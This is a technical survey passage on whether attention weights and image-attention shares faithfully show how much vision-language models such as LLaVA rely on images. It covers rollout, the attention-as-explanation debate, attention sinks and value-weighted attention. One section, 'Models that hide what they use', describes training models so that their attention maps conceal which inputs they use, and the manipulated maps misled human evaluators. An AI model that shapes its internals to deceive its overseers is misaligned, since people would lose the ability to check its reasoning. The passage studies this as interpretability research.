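The function $f$ decreases with depth, so the score favors early layers by design and is a poor basis for claims about which layers contain the most important visual heads. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) uses a similar pair of criteria, high image share and low entropy, without favoring early layers. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) counts only attention to the image tokens relevant to the text, which deals with the problem more directly but requires knowing which tokens are relevant.

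Bi and colleagues tested whether their high-scoring heads mattered by dividing each model into thirds and masking 20 heads at a time. Masking the top 20 heads in the first third of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its accuracy on the benchmark MMBench by 24 points, compared with 3 points for 20 random heads from the same third. Masking the top heads lowered accuracy by 12 points in the middle third and 7 in the last, compared with 2 and 1 for random heads. Each comparison stays within one third of the model, so the built-in bias toward early layers can't explain the gaps. Their exact sizes are less certain, because the paper reports the unmasked model's accuracy as 75.44 percent in one set of results and 77.64 percent in another.

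The masked heads may also do work that isn't visual. POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When Bi and colleagues masked the top 50 early heads, accuracy on POPE fell from about 86 to 16 percent. A model that had lost only its access to the image could still get about half the answers right by always answering "no". At 16 percent, the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so at least some of these heads must do something more general.

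Models built on the same language model mostly had the same visual heads, with correlations above 0.8 between their head scores. Between models from different families, the correlation was below 0.1. Bi and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but one would expect a low correlation anyway because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if a Vicuna-based model and a Llama 3-based one both contain heads that do the same job, there is no reason for head 12 in one to match head 12 in the other.

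A head that attends to the right image tokens also does not necessarily pass on their information. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) used prompts with several images to search for heads whose attention pointed to the target image and for heads whose output carried that image's information. The two searches did not always select the same heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) chose heads in LLaVA from their outputs, without using attention weights. Intervening on just 16 or 32 of them significantly disrupted image classification; random heads from the same layers served as the control.

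How well image attention identifies the important heads seems to depend on the model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) used activation patching on counting questions, copying a head's output from one run into another to see how much the answer changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the important heads were mostly in the middle layers and also attended most to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads with the highest image attention were in the first layer, but the most important layers for counting were 14 and 22.

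### What an average over heads hides

Take two models, each with a single layer of eight heads:

| | Head 1 | Heads 2 to 8, each | Mean image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Switching off head 1 removes an eighth of the image attention in model A and more than half of it in model B. The average can also stay the same while the distribution of image attention across heads changes. Suppose a new question causes model B's specialized head, head 1, to drop from 0.90 to 0.20 and the other seven heads to rise from 0.10 to 0.20. Each head in model B now has the same image attention as in model A, and the mean is still 0.20.

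Real models are closer to B. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) mapped all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that image attention was mostly in a subset of heads, with a different pattern in each layer. *SparseMM* (2025) examined the other heads in a version of LLaVA-NeXT and found that many either did not attend to the image or put disproportionate weight on unimportant parts of it. An average image share counts that weight the same as attention to the object in the question.

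Published figures often average over layers as well. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) reports attention shares for Qwen3-VL-8B averaged over 32 heads in each of six layers, or 192 of the model's 1,152 heads across 36 layers. The six layers include the first and last, where Sammani and Deligiannis found relatively low image attention even in Qwen3-VL's most image-focused heads. A different choice of six layers could give a different share.

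### Tracing attention through the layers

After the first layer, each position contains a mixture of information from different tokens. Averaging attention over layers ignores this and treats attention in layer 20 as attention to the original tokens. If the word "banana" in a question takes information from the picture in layer 5, and the last token of the prompt attends to "banana" in layer 20, some of the information the last token receives came from the picture. An image share still counts all of that attention as attention to text. Later experiments have tested how much image information passes through text tokens in this way, but a method for estimating it from attention weights alone already existed.

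Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called it attention rollout. They start from the residual stream. If $V_\ell$ contains the vectors at all positions and $W_\ell$ is the table of attention weights, averaged over heads, a simplified layer is

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + W_\ell V_\ell = (W_\ell + I)\,V_\ell$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own vector. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again. Rollout then multiplies the matrices for all $L$ layers:

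$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each path from input token $j$ to position $i$ contributes the product of the weights along it, and the entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum of these contributions. Summing $R_{ij}$ over the image tokens gives a rolled-out image share for position $i$.

Suppose a prompt has only an image token, a question token and a last token, in that order, and the model has two layers. In layer 1, the question token puts 0.8 of its attention on the image and 0.2 on itself, while the last token puts 0.2 on the image, 0.2 on the question and 0.6 on itself. In layer 2, the last token puts 0.1 on the image, 0.8 on the question and 0.1 on itself. Its image share, averaged over the two layers, is 0.15. After the halving, rollout gives

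$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.10 = 0.265$$

The three terms are the image token's direct contribution in layer 2, its contribution through the question token, and the contribution the last token had already received from it in layer 1. More than half of the total, 0.16, came through the question token.

Attention rollout depends on strong assumptions. It gives attention and the residual stream equal weight in every layer, although either could be much larger in practice. It treats all heads as equally important, and it leaves out the feed-forward networks, the value vectors and the output matrix $W_O$. It also can't represent one contribution canceling another, because its weights are never negative. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the model's internal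 vectors change.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer text model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, this change had a rank correlation of 0.29 with ordinary attention and 0.71 with rollout. But ordinary attention in the first layer, before information from different tokens has mixed much, reached 0.69. In a second test, on a model that classifies sentence sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token. The last-layer correlations were low, at 0.09 for ordinary attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that neither test used a benchmark where relevance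 is defined independently of the model.

Those models had no causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models with one, rollout is biased toward the start of the sequence. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps its whole share, while every later token loses some of its share to earlier tokens at each layer. In the three-token example, the image token comes first. If eight more layers repeat the attention of layer 2, with the question token dividing its attention equally between the image and itself, the last token's rolled-out image share rises from 0.265 to 0.91. Yet the last token's attention to the image never exceeds 0.2 in any layer. In LLaVA the sequence starts with text, so the same bias would favor the system prompt over the image. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before using rollout on such models.

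## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

When Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout in 2020, researchers working on text models had been arguing for about a year over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of the experiments used small text classifiers and tested whether the words with the most attention were the words that mattered. An image share is a sum over hundreds of tokens in a much deeper model, so only some of the results apply to it.

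### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between how plausible an explanation is, meaning how convincing people find it, and how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would believe it.

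An attention map concentrated on a banana is a plausible explanation for a model's answer about the banana's color. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether such a map is faithful to how the model works, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need the map. They also rule out tests that depend on the correct answers, because an explanation must be faithful for wrong outputs too. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help people make better decisions without showing how the model works. By the same reasoning, a higher share of attention on image tokens for correct answers would not make that share a faithful measure.

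According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests of faithfulness rest on one or more of three assumptions:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- When a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning is similar.
- Parts of the input contribute independently, so a researcher can measure a part's importance by erasing it.

They describe these assumptions without endorsing them. Independence is especially doubtful for a vision-language model, because the question "What color is it?" and a photograph of a banana produce the answer "yellow" only together.

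### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested classifiers built on a BiLSTM. This is a recurrent network that goes through a text in both directions, so its vector $h_t$ for each word can contain information from all the other words. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

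$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

They ranked the words by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one based on gradients and the other on how much the output changed when each word was removed in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none.

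On movie reviews from IMDB, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two measures ranked a little over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order. On messages about baseball and hockey, $\tau$ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the IMDB figure rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low agreement by mixing information between words before the attention layer.

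They then took trained models and shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, keeping everything else fixed. In many cases the output hardly changed, even where one word had originally received a large weight. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a large weight, but the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

A second experiment searched for new weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the prediction by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Slightly simplified, the search was:

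$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\bigl(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\bigr) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference in predicted probability. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the negative review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that presenting the highlighted words as the reason for a prediction can be misleading.

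Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the model's predictions for these records, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the diagnosis.

Similarity among the vectors $h_t$ may be part of the explanation. If they were all identical, their weighted average would be the same for any set of weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites later research that found the vectors in such recurrent models to be highly similar.

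### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention identifies which inputs to the attention layer are important, regardless of what information those inputs already contain. In trained text classifiers, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the output layer.

Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the highest weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4. In a model whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in about 84 to 90 percent of documents. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since any one of several sentences in a question about sport may be enough to identify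 the topic. Image patches are often redundant in the same way. If one patch of a banana were removed, a model could still get the banana's color from the others.

They also removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed, then did the same in order of gradient, on 16 models whose encoders mix information between words or sentences. In ten of these models, the gradient order took fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it took fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

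These results support Serrano and Smith's description of attention as a noisy predictor of importance. They tested only the final attention layer and warn that multi-head attention and lower layers could behave differently.

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. A trained model calculates its attention weights with parameters it learned along with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, and finding another doesn't make it false. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the classifier outputs a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights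 lead to the same output.

They proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the classifier with equal weights on all words and see whether it gets worse. Using equal rather than learned weights lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news. When a classifier barely benefits from learned weights, as with the news articles, finding that shuffling them has little effect is weak evidence about attention in models that need it.

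Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies without an adversary by training eight copies of each classifier from different random starting points. On short movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the copies attended to similar words. On records of patients without diabetes, attention already varied a lot between copies, so the divergent weights Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

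They also took the weights from a trained LSTM classifier and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. These are its F1 scores with weights from different sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
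| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In the remaining test, which produced the adversary in the last row, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On IMDB, its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, while its predictions differed by an average of only 0.022 and its F1 score was as good. So a single trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. However, the adversary's weights worked poorly in the simpler network on three of the four tasks, which suggests that ordinary training puts attention on more useful words. This result is good evidence that the LSTM's weights identify words useful for the task, but weaker evidence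 that the LSTM's own predictions depended on them.

### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, measured the total attention on a whole class of tokens, as an image share does. They chose tokens $D$ that a model needed for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in D} \alpha_i\Bigr)$$

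The penalty grows as the total attention on $D$ approaches one, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In one experiment, each input combined a movie review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the model had to classify the review's sentiment. The model was BERT, a 12-layer text transformer that predicts from a CLS token. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the review and the Wikipedia sentence but let CLS attend to both.

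After ordinary training, CLS put 59.0 percent of its attention on the review, averaged over heads, and accuracy was 90.8 percent. With the penalty, its attention to the review fell below 0.01 percent, but accuracy was 90.9 percent. Without the review, accuracy was 50.4 percent, so the model trained with the penalty must still have been using it.

Simpler models made up for the lost attention in different ways. In a BiLSTM trained to identify gender from biographies, information about the pronouns spread into the representations of neighboring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the model still classified more than 99 percent of the biographies correctly. A model without such mixing produced much longer vectors for the pronouns, so small weights on them had more effect. It is less clear how BERT compensated. The description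 of the penalty doesn't specify which layers it covered, so information from the review may have reached CLS through other layers.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed attention maps to three graduate students. The maps came from models that used gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians, with about 96 percent accuracy. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, and none when they saw manipulated ones. The manipulated maps were not faithful to the models, but the students still found them plausible, giving them an average trust score of 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary maps.

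Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention weights that no model produced does not apply here, because these models computed their own weights. But they were trained with a penalty that made the weights hide which inputs the models used, and ordinary training has no such penalty.

Attention weights can also fail to reflect a token's importance when no one has tried to make them misleading. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that the pattern of weights can itself carry information to later layers. For example, a head might attend to a comma in positive movie reviews and to a period in negative ones. Later layers could then get the sentiment from which punctuation mark the head had copied, though neither mark has anything to do with the movie.

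### Saliency methods and the sign problem

Bastings and Filippova question the reason for using attention at all. If the goal is to find out which inputs mattered for a prediction, they argue, saliency methods are designed for that. One of the simplest multiplies an input vector by the gradient of the output score $f$:

$$S_j = \nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$$

This estimates how much input $x_j$ contributed to the score over the whole calculation, from input to output. An attention weight covers only one step, by which point the model may already have mixed the inputs. Computing a gradient requires an extra backward pass through the model, which Bastings and Filippova consider a minor drawback. They acknowledge that saliency methods can be unreliable too, and that a list of scores for separate tokens can't fully explain a complex model. They still consider it worthwhile to study what attention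 heads do.

Unlike a saliency score, an attention weight can't be negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative, so "good service" presumably counts against that prediction, but both phrases get positive attention weights.

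One test removes the token with the largest score. If that score was positive, the model's confidence in its original answer should fall, and a rise counts as a violation. In VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answered questions about images, the violation rate was 45.4 percent for raw attention and 46.8 percent for random scores. Attention rollout did little better, at 43.4 percent. A method that combines attention with gradients across all layers had a rate of 21.2 percent.

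Attention did contain some information about the size of a token's effect, with a rank correlation of 0.36 compared with zero for random scores. Another comparison by Liu and colleagues, on the visual question-answering test VQA 2.0, helps separate size from sign:

| Score for each token | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 25% |
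| Weight × full gradient | 6% |

Adding only the sign keeps the same token ranked first but allows its score to be negative. Adding only the size keeps every score positive but can change which token ranks first. Each change helped about equally, so the missing sign is only part of the problem. The token with the most attention is also often one whose removal doesn't reliably lower the model's confidence.

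### From single tokens to an image share

Apart from the work by Pruthi and colleagues, these experiments mostly treat attention as a ranking of individual inputs. An image share doesn't rank image tokens. If $\pi$ is any rearrangement of the weights within the set of image tokens $I$, then

$$\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_{\pi(j)} = \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j$$

If a head puts 0.25 of its weight on the banana's peel, 0.10 on the table and 0.05 on the wall, the image share is 0.40. Swapping the weights of the peel and the wall changes the attention map a lot but leaves the image share at 0.40. Repeating Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment within the image could therefore undermine a claim about which patch mattered, but it could not change the image share.

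Rearranging attention among the image tokens can change a model's answer even when the total attention on the image stays the same. The answer changed when Wang and Li spread attention evenly over the image tokens. Jain and Wallace, in contrast, found that different attention could produce the same output.

To challenge the image share itself, a researcher has to move attention between the image and everything else. Let $s$ be one head's image share. Let $u$ be the weighted average of what the head copies from the image tokens, and $w$ the same for all other tokens. The head's output is

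$$o = s\,u + (1 - s)\,w$$

If the share changes to $s'$ while the distribution within each group stays the same, the output changes by

$$o' - o = (s' - s)(u - w)$$

The change is small if the head copies nearly the same thing from both groups, and a large change may not matter if later layers don't use it. An adversarial test would look for the largest change in $s$ that leaves the model's answer probabilities almost unchanged. If a head's share could go from 0.40 to 0.05 without affecting the answer, the 0.40 would be poor evidence that the answer depended on what that head copied from the image. None of the studies in this dispute included such a test on a vision-language model like LLaVA.

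With 1,024 heads to adjust separately, such a search would have a great deal of freedom, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would apply again. A stricter version would multiply every attention weight on the image by the same factor $c$ and rescale all the weights to sum to one, which gives

$$s' = \frac{c\,s}{c\,s + 1 - s}$$

With $c = 0.5$, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.25. Setting $c$ to zero blocks attention to the image completely, as attention knockout experiments do.

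The correlation test also has to change, because with two groups, image and text, each example provides one pair to rank and $\tau$ can only be 1 or −1. A more informative test would check across many questions whether the image matters more to the answer when the image share is higher. The result could differ between models and tasks. For example, the image share might be informative for one-word answers about color but not for long descriptions. This possibility fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of declaring a method faithful or not.

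Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls are also worth adapting. Researchers could train copies of the same vision-language model from different random starting points and compare their image shares. If the copies depended equally on images but had shares of 0.20 and 0.50, a similar gap between two published models would be weak evidence that one relied more on images. Researchers could also hold the share constant for every question to test whether the model needs to vary it.

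The objection about mixing applies more strongly to a vision-language model, which can have 32 layers of attention instead of one. Mixing also affects the two modalities differently, because the causal mask lets information pass from the image to the question but not back. Attention to the question in late layers can therefore pass on image information, as in the rollout example, so a low share of attention to the image in those layers is weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the image.

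The findings of Pruthi and colleagues apply most directly here, because they already concern attention summed over a class of tokens. Their input paired a review with a Wikipedia sentence, much as a vision-language model's input pairs an image with text, and their BERT model depended on the review with almost no measured attention to it. Training a model directly to change its image share could therefore change that share without changing the model's reliance on images. The findings don't show that ordinary vision-language models behave in the same way.

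Attention weights also don't show whether the image made an answer more or less likely, and adding them up can hide opposing effects within the image. Suppose the peel of a banana adds 3 to the score for "yellow" and its green stem subtracts 2. The net effect is 1 and the sizes of the two effects add up to 5, but neither figure can be worked out from an image share of 0.40. The image as a whole can also count against the answer. When a model says that strawberries are usually red despite a picture of a blue one, the picture probably makes "red" less likely. Yet the PaliGemma heads that Lietzow and colleagues singled out still attend heavily to the image for such questions. Modality reliance, as defined here, includes influence in either direction, but the direction must be known before one can say that the image supported an answer.

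A researcher could follow Bastings and Filippova and add up the saliency scores $S_j$ of the image tokens instead. The total could be positive or negative, and it would include image information that reached the answer through text tokens. But multiplying the gradient by the input only estimates the effect of shrinking each image token to a vector of zeros. The model may never have received such a vector in training, and the vector doesn't represent a blank picture or a different picture.

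## Attention sinks and value vectors

An image share counts all attention equally, regardless of the tokens' value vectors. But a head can put half its attention on a token and copy almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero. Tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content are called attention sinks. Both text and image tokens can be sinks, so sinks can make an image share overstate or understate how much a model relies on the image.

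### Why softmax produces sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one at every position, even when no visible token has useful information for that head. Suppose a head copies color information, and the current word is "the". If the head spread its weight evenly over 600 tokens with value vectors of norm 2, it could add an irrelevant vector of norm up to 2 to the residual stream. If it put 0.95 of its weight on one token with a value vector of norm 0.1 and the rest on the others, its output would have a norm of at most $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.195$.

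In text models, the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) cites earlier research that found the sink's value vectors to be much shorter than those of other tokens.

Sinks often have unusual vectors in the residual stream too. A few fixed dimensions have values thousands of times larger than is typical, called massive activations. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most text models, an early feed-forward network produces them abruptly and they last until the final layers. Before each attention calculation, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. After rescaling, vectors with enormous values in the same few dimensions are nearly the same, whatever their other values are. Tokens with massive activations therefore have nearly identical keys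 and values, so a head that has learned to match one such key can match them all.

### Sinks among the image tokens

Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends heavily to the same irrelevant patches of a picture whether the current word is "knife" or "cup". These patches had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as the first token of the sequence. LLaVA inherited these dimensions from Llama 2, the text model it descends from. To identify visual sinks, they compare the larger of the two entries with the root mean square of all $D$ entries in the token's vector $x$:

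$$\phi(x) = \frac{\max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} |x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

An image token counts as a visual sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. Visual sinks appear in the first few layers and persist to the last. In photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, 90.5 percent of visual sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens.

When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked attention to the same number of random image tokens. So a head's image share can include a lot of attention that makes almost no difference to the answer.

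Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, deleted the visual sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input, and the model's average benchmark score stayed at 52.7. They also deleted tokens with unusually long vectors in CLIP's last layer, which earlier researchers had often interpreted as summaries of the whole image. This gave an average of 52.8, whether or not the visual sinks were also deleted. The language model gives these CLIP tokens little attention, so a token that stands out in the vision encoder is not necessarily a sink in the language model.

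Removing visual sinks shifts their attention to other tokens. In one example from *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the visual sinks received 0.053 of the attention. After the researchers removed them, attention to the text sinks in the system prompt rose by 0.051. The share of attention on image tokens must have fallen by about 0.05, because hardly any of the freed attention went to other image tokens.

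Softmax alone could explain this transfer. If the other scores stay the same, removing tokens with total weight $m$ multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-m)$, so most of the freed attention goes to the tokens that already had the most. The text sinks would gain 0.051 this way if they started with about 0.90 of the attention. That is plausible, since in the FastV paper's measurements of the same model, the system prompt received 85 percent of all attention after layer 2.

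In another *VisiPruner* experiment, Fan and colleagues moved all the attention on the image to a single image token in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. This kept the image's share of attention the same but cut the text tokens off from the rest of the image in those layers. Accuracy on GQA was between 61.55 and 61.98 percent, depending on the token chosen, compared with 61.95 percent for the unmodified model. When they blocked attention to the image completely in these layers, accuracy fell to 57.41 percent. Accuracy evidently depended on the text tokens being able to attend to some image token, but hardly on which patch they copied from.

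This is a serious problem for the image share, because LLaVA's image attention is highest in the early layers. High image attention can still be informative in later layers. In layers 9 to 15, masking the 10 percent of image tokens with the most attention lowered accuracy on GQA to 54.09 percent, while masking the 10 percent with the least left it at 61.93 percent.

### Reallocating attention from sinks

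Since blocking visual sinks did so little harm, Kang and colleagues treated the attention on sinks as a budget to spend on the rest of the image. Their method first selects heads with an image share of at least 0.2, then calculates how much of that share falls outside the sinks:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in I \setminus I_{\text{sink}}} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j}$$

Here $I_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of visual sinks. The method selects heads where $r$ exceeds a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the type of task. In these heads, it takes 60 percent of the weight on every sink, text or image, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

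Suppose a head puts 0.50 of its weight on the first token, 0.05 on visual sinks, 0.25 on other image tokens and 0.20 on the remaining text. Its $r$ is $0.25/0.30$, or 0.83. The method moves $0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.33$ of the weight, mostly from the first token, to the other image tokens. Their weight rises to 0.58, the weight on the visual sinks falls to 0.02, and the total image share doubles from 0.30 to 0.60.

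The gains were usually modest. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, but only from 78.5 to 78.6 on VQA 2.0. Kang and colleagues tuned the settings on a random 10 percent of the items in some of the benchmarks they reported, which may account for part of the improvement.

Applying the method to every head instead of the selected ones left the model unable to generate responses, and it scored zero on all three benchmarks in that comparison. Attention on sinks is therefore surplus in some heads but not all. On POPE, LLaVA's F1 score rose from 85.9 to 86.5 when the freed attention went to the image, but fell to 70.3 when the freed attention went only to text.

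The ratio $r$ may be more useful for measurement than for raising scores. Blocking image attention in the selected heads lowered accuracy on POPE more than blocking it in random heads, while blocking it in all the heads that did not qualify had little effect. More heads also qualified at "Sub", the start of "Subway", which the model had to read from the picture, than at "in", which it could infer from the question. This last comparison is only an illustration, but it suggests that image attention better tracks how much the model needs the image once the sinks are left out.

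### Whether visual sinks matter

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5. Ngnawé and colleagues looked for massive activations on image tokens in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an activation as massive only if it was at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. They found these activations in ten models, on 1.7 to 100 percent of images depending on the model, and none in the other fifteen.

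The threshold used by Kang and colleagues, $\phi \ge 20$, gave very different results, selecting between 83 and 100 percent of all image tokens in 21 of the 25 models. This can happen because the fraction of a vector's squared length in one dimension is $\phi^2/D$. With 4,096 dimensions, a token passes if one sink dimension accounts for about 10 percent of its squared length, which doesn't require an extreme value. If nearly every image token passed, "blocking the sinks" would mean blocking nearly the whole image, and $r$ would be close to zero in every head. The masking results suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't have this problem, but researchers can't assume that the threshold works in other models.

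Massive activations usually occurred alongside concentrated attention. In nine of the ten models that had massive activations, about 97 percent of the runs with one had at least one deep layer where a single image token received at least 30 percent of the attention on the image. In the tenth model, Molmo2-8B, only 24 to 34 percent of such runs did. Some models had attention sinks among the image tokens without any massive activations.

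To test whether the massive activations affect the output, Ngnawé and colleagues removed the component of the feed-forward network's input that triggers them. In eight models, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same, and scores for captions and open questions barely changed. In the other two models, the wording often changed, with Molmo2-8B giving the same caption for only 53 percent of images and Pixtral-12B for 13 percent. Removing a random component instead left 88 and 63 percent of the captions unchanged, respectively, so disturbing the input in general explains only part of the effect.

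These results are the best evidence that massive activations on image tokens matter in some models. They don't show that the activations help, since Pixtral's caption score and its accuracy on open questions both rose without them. Ngnawé and colleagues don't establish what the activations do.

Answers that stay stable after a visual sink is removed also don't prove that sinks do nothing, because a text sink may have taken over. *VisiPruner* includes a case where this replacement failed. Blocking attention to all image tokens in layer 1 of two LLaVA models lowered their average score from 72.6 to 65.2. When attention was blocked in layers 2 to 7 instead, where the system prompt could absorb it, the score was 72.1.

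Ngnawé and colleagues found that image tokens that later develop massive activations first attend heavily to the text sink. When the researchers blocked this, the attention moved to other image tokens with value vectors 1.9 to 6.5 times as long. The information copied from those tokens overwrote the original tokens' own vectors, and in nine of the ten models the massive activation then failed to form on at least 75 percent of images. Attending to a sink can therefore help a token keep the information it already contains.

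A sink's small value vector can also affect a model's predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in the layers with sinks, and the predictions got steadily worse. These vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors had a similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Because the other tokens' vectors partly share a direction, small attention weights on many of them add up along it, and the sink's vector appears to cancel part of that sum. Whether visual sinks do the same is an open question.

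### Weighting attention by the value vector

A natural correction is to multiply each attention weight by the size of what it scales. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this for text models in 2020, and Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, applied it to vision-language models. Let $f_j = v_j W_O$ be the projected value, meaning the value vector after the head's output matrix. The size of token $j$'s contribution to position $i$ is then

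$$\|\alpha_{ij} f_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f_j\|$$

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on image tokens whose projected values have norm 0.2, and 0.1 on question tokens whose projected values have norm 3. The remaining 0.3 goes to the first token, whose value is almost zero. The image contributes $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and the question contributes $0.1 \times 3 = 0.30$. The image gets six times as much attention as the question but contributes less than half as much.

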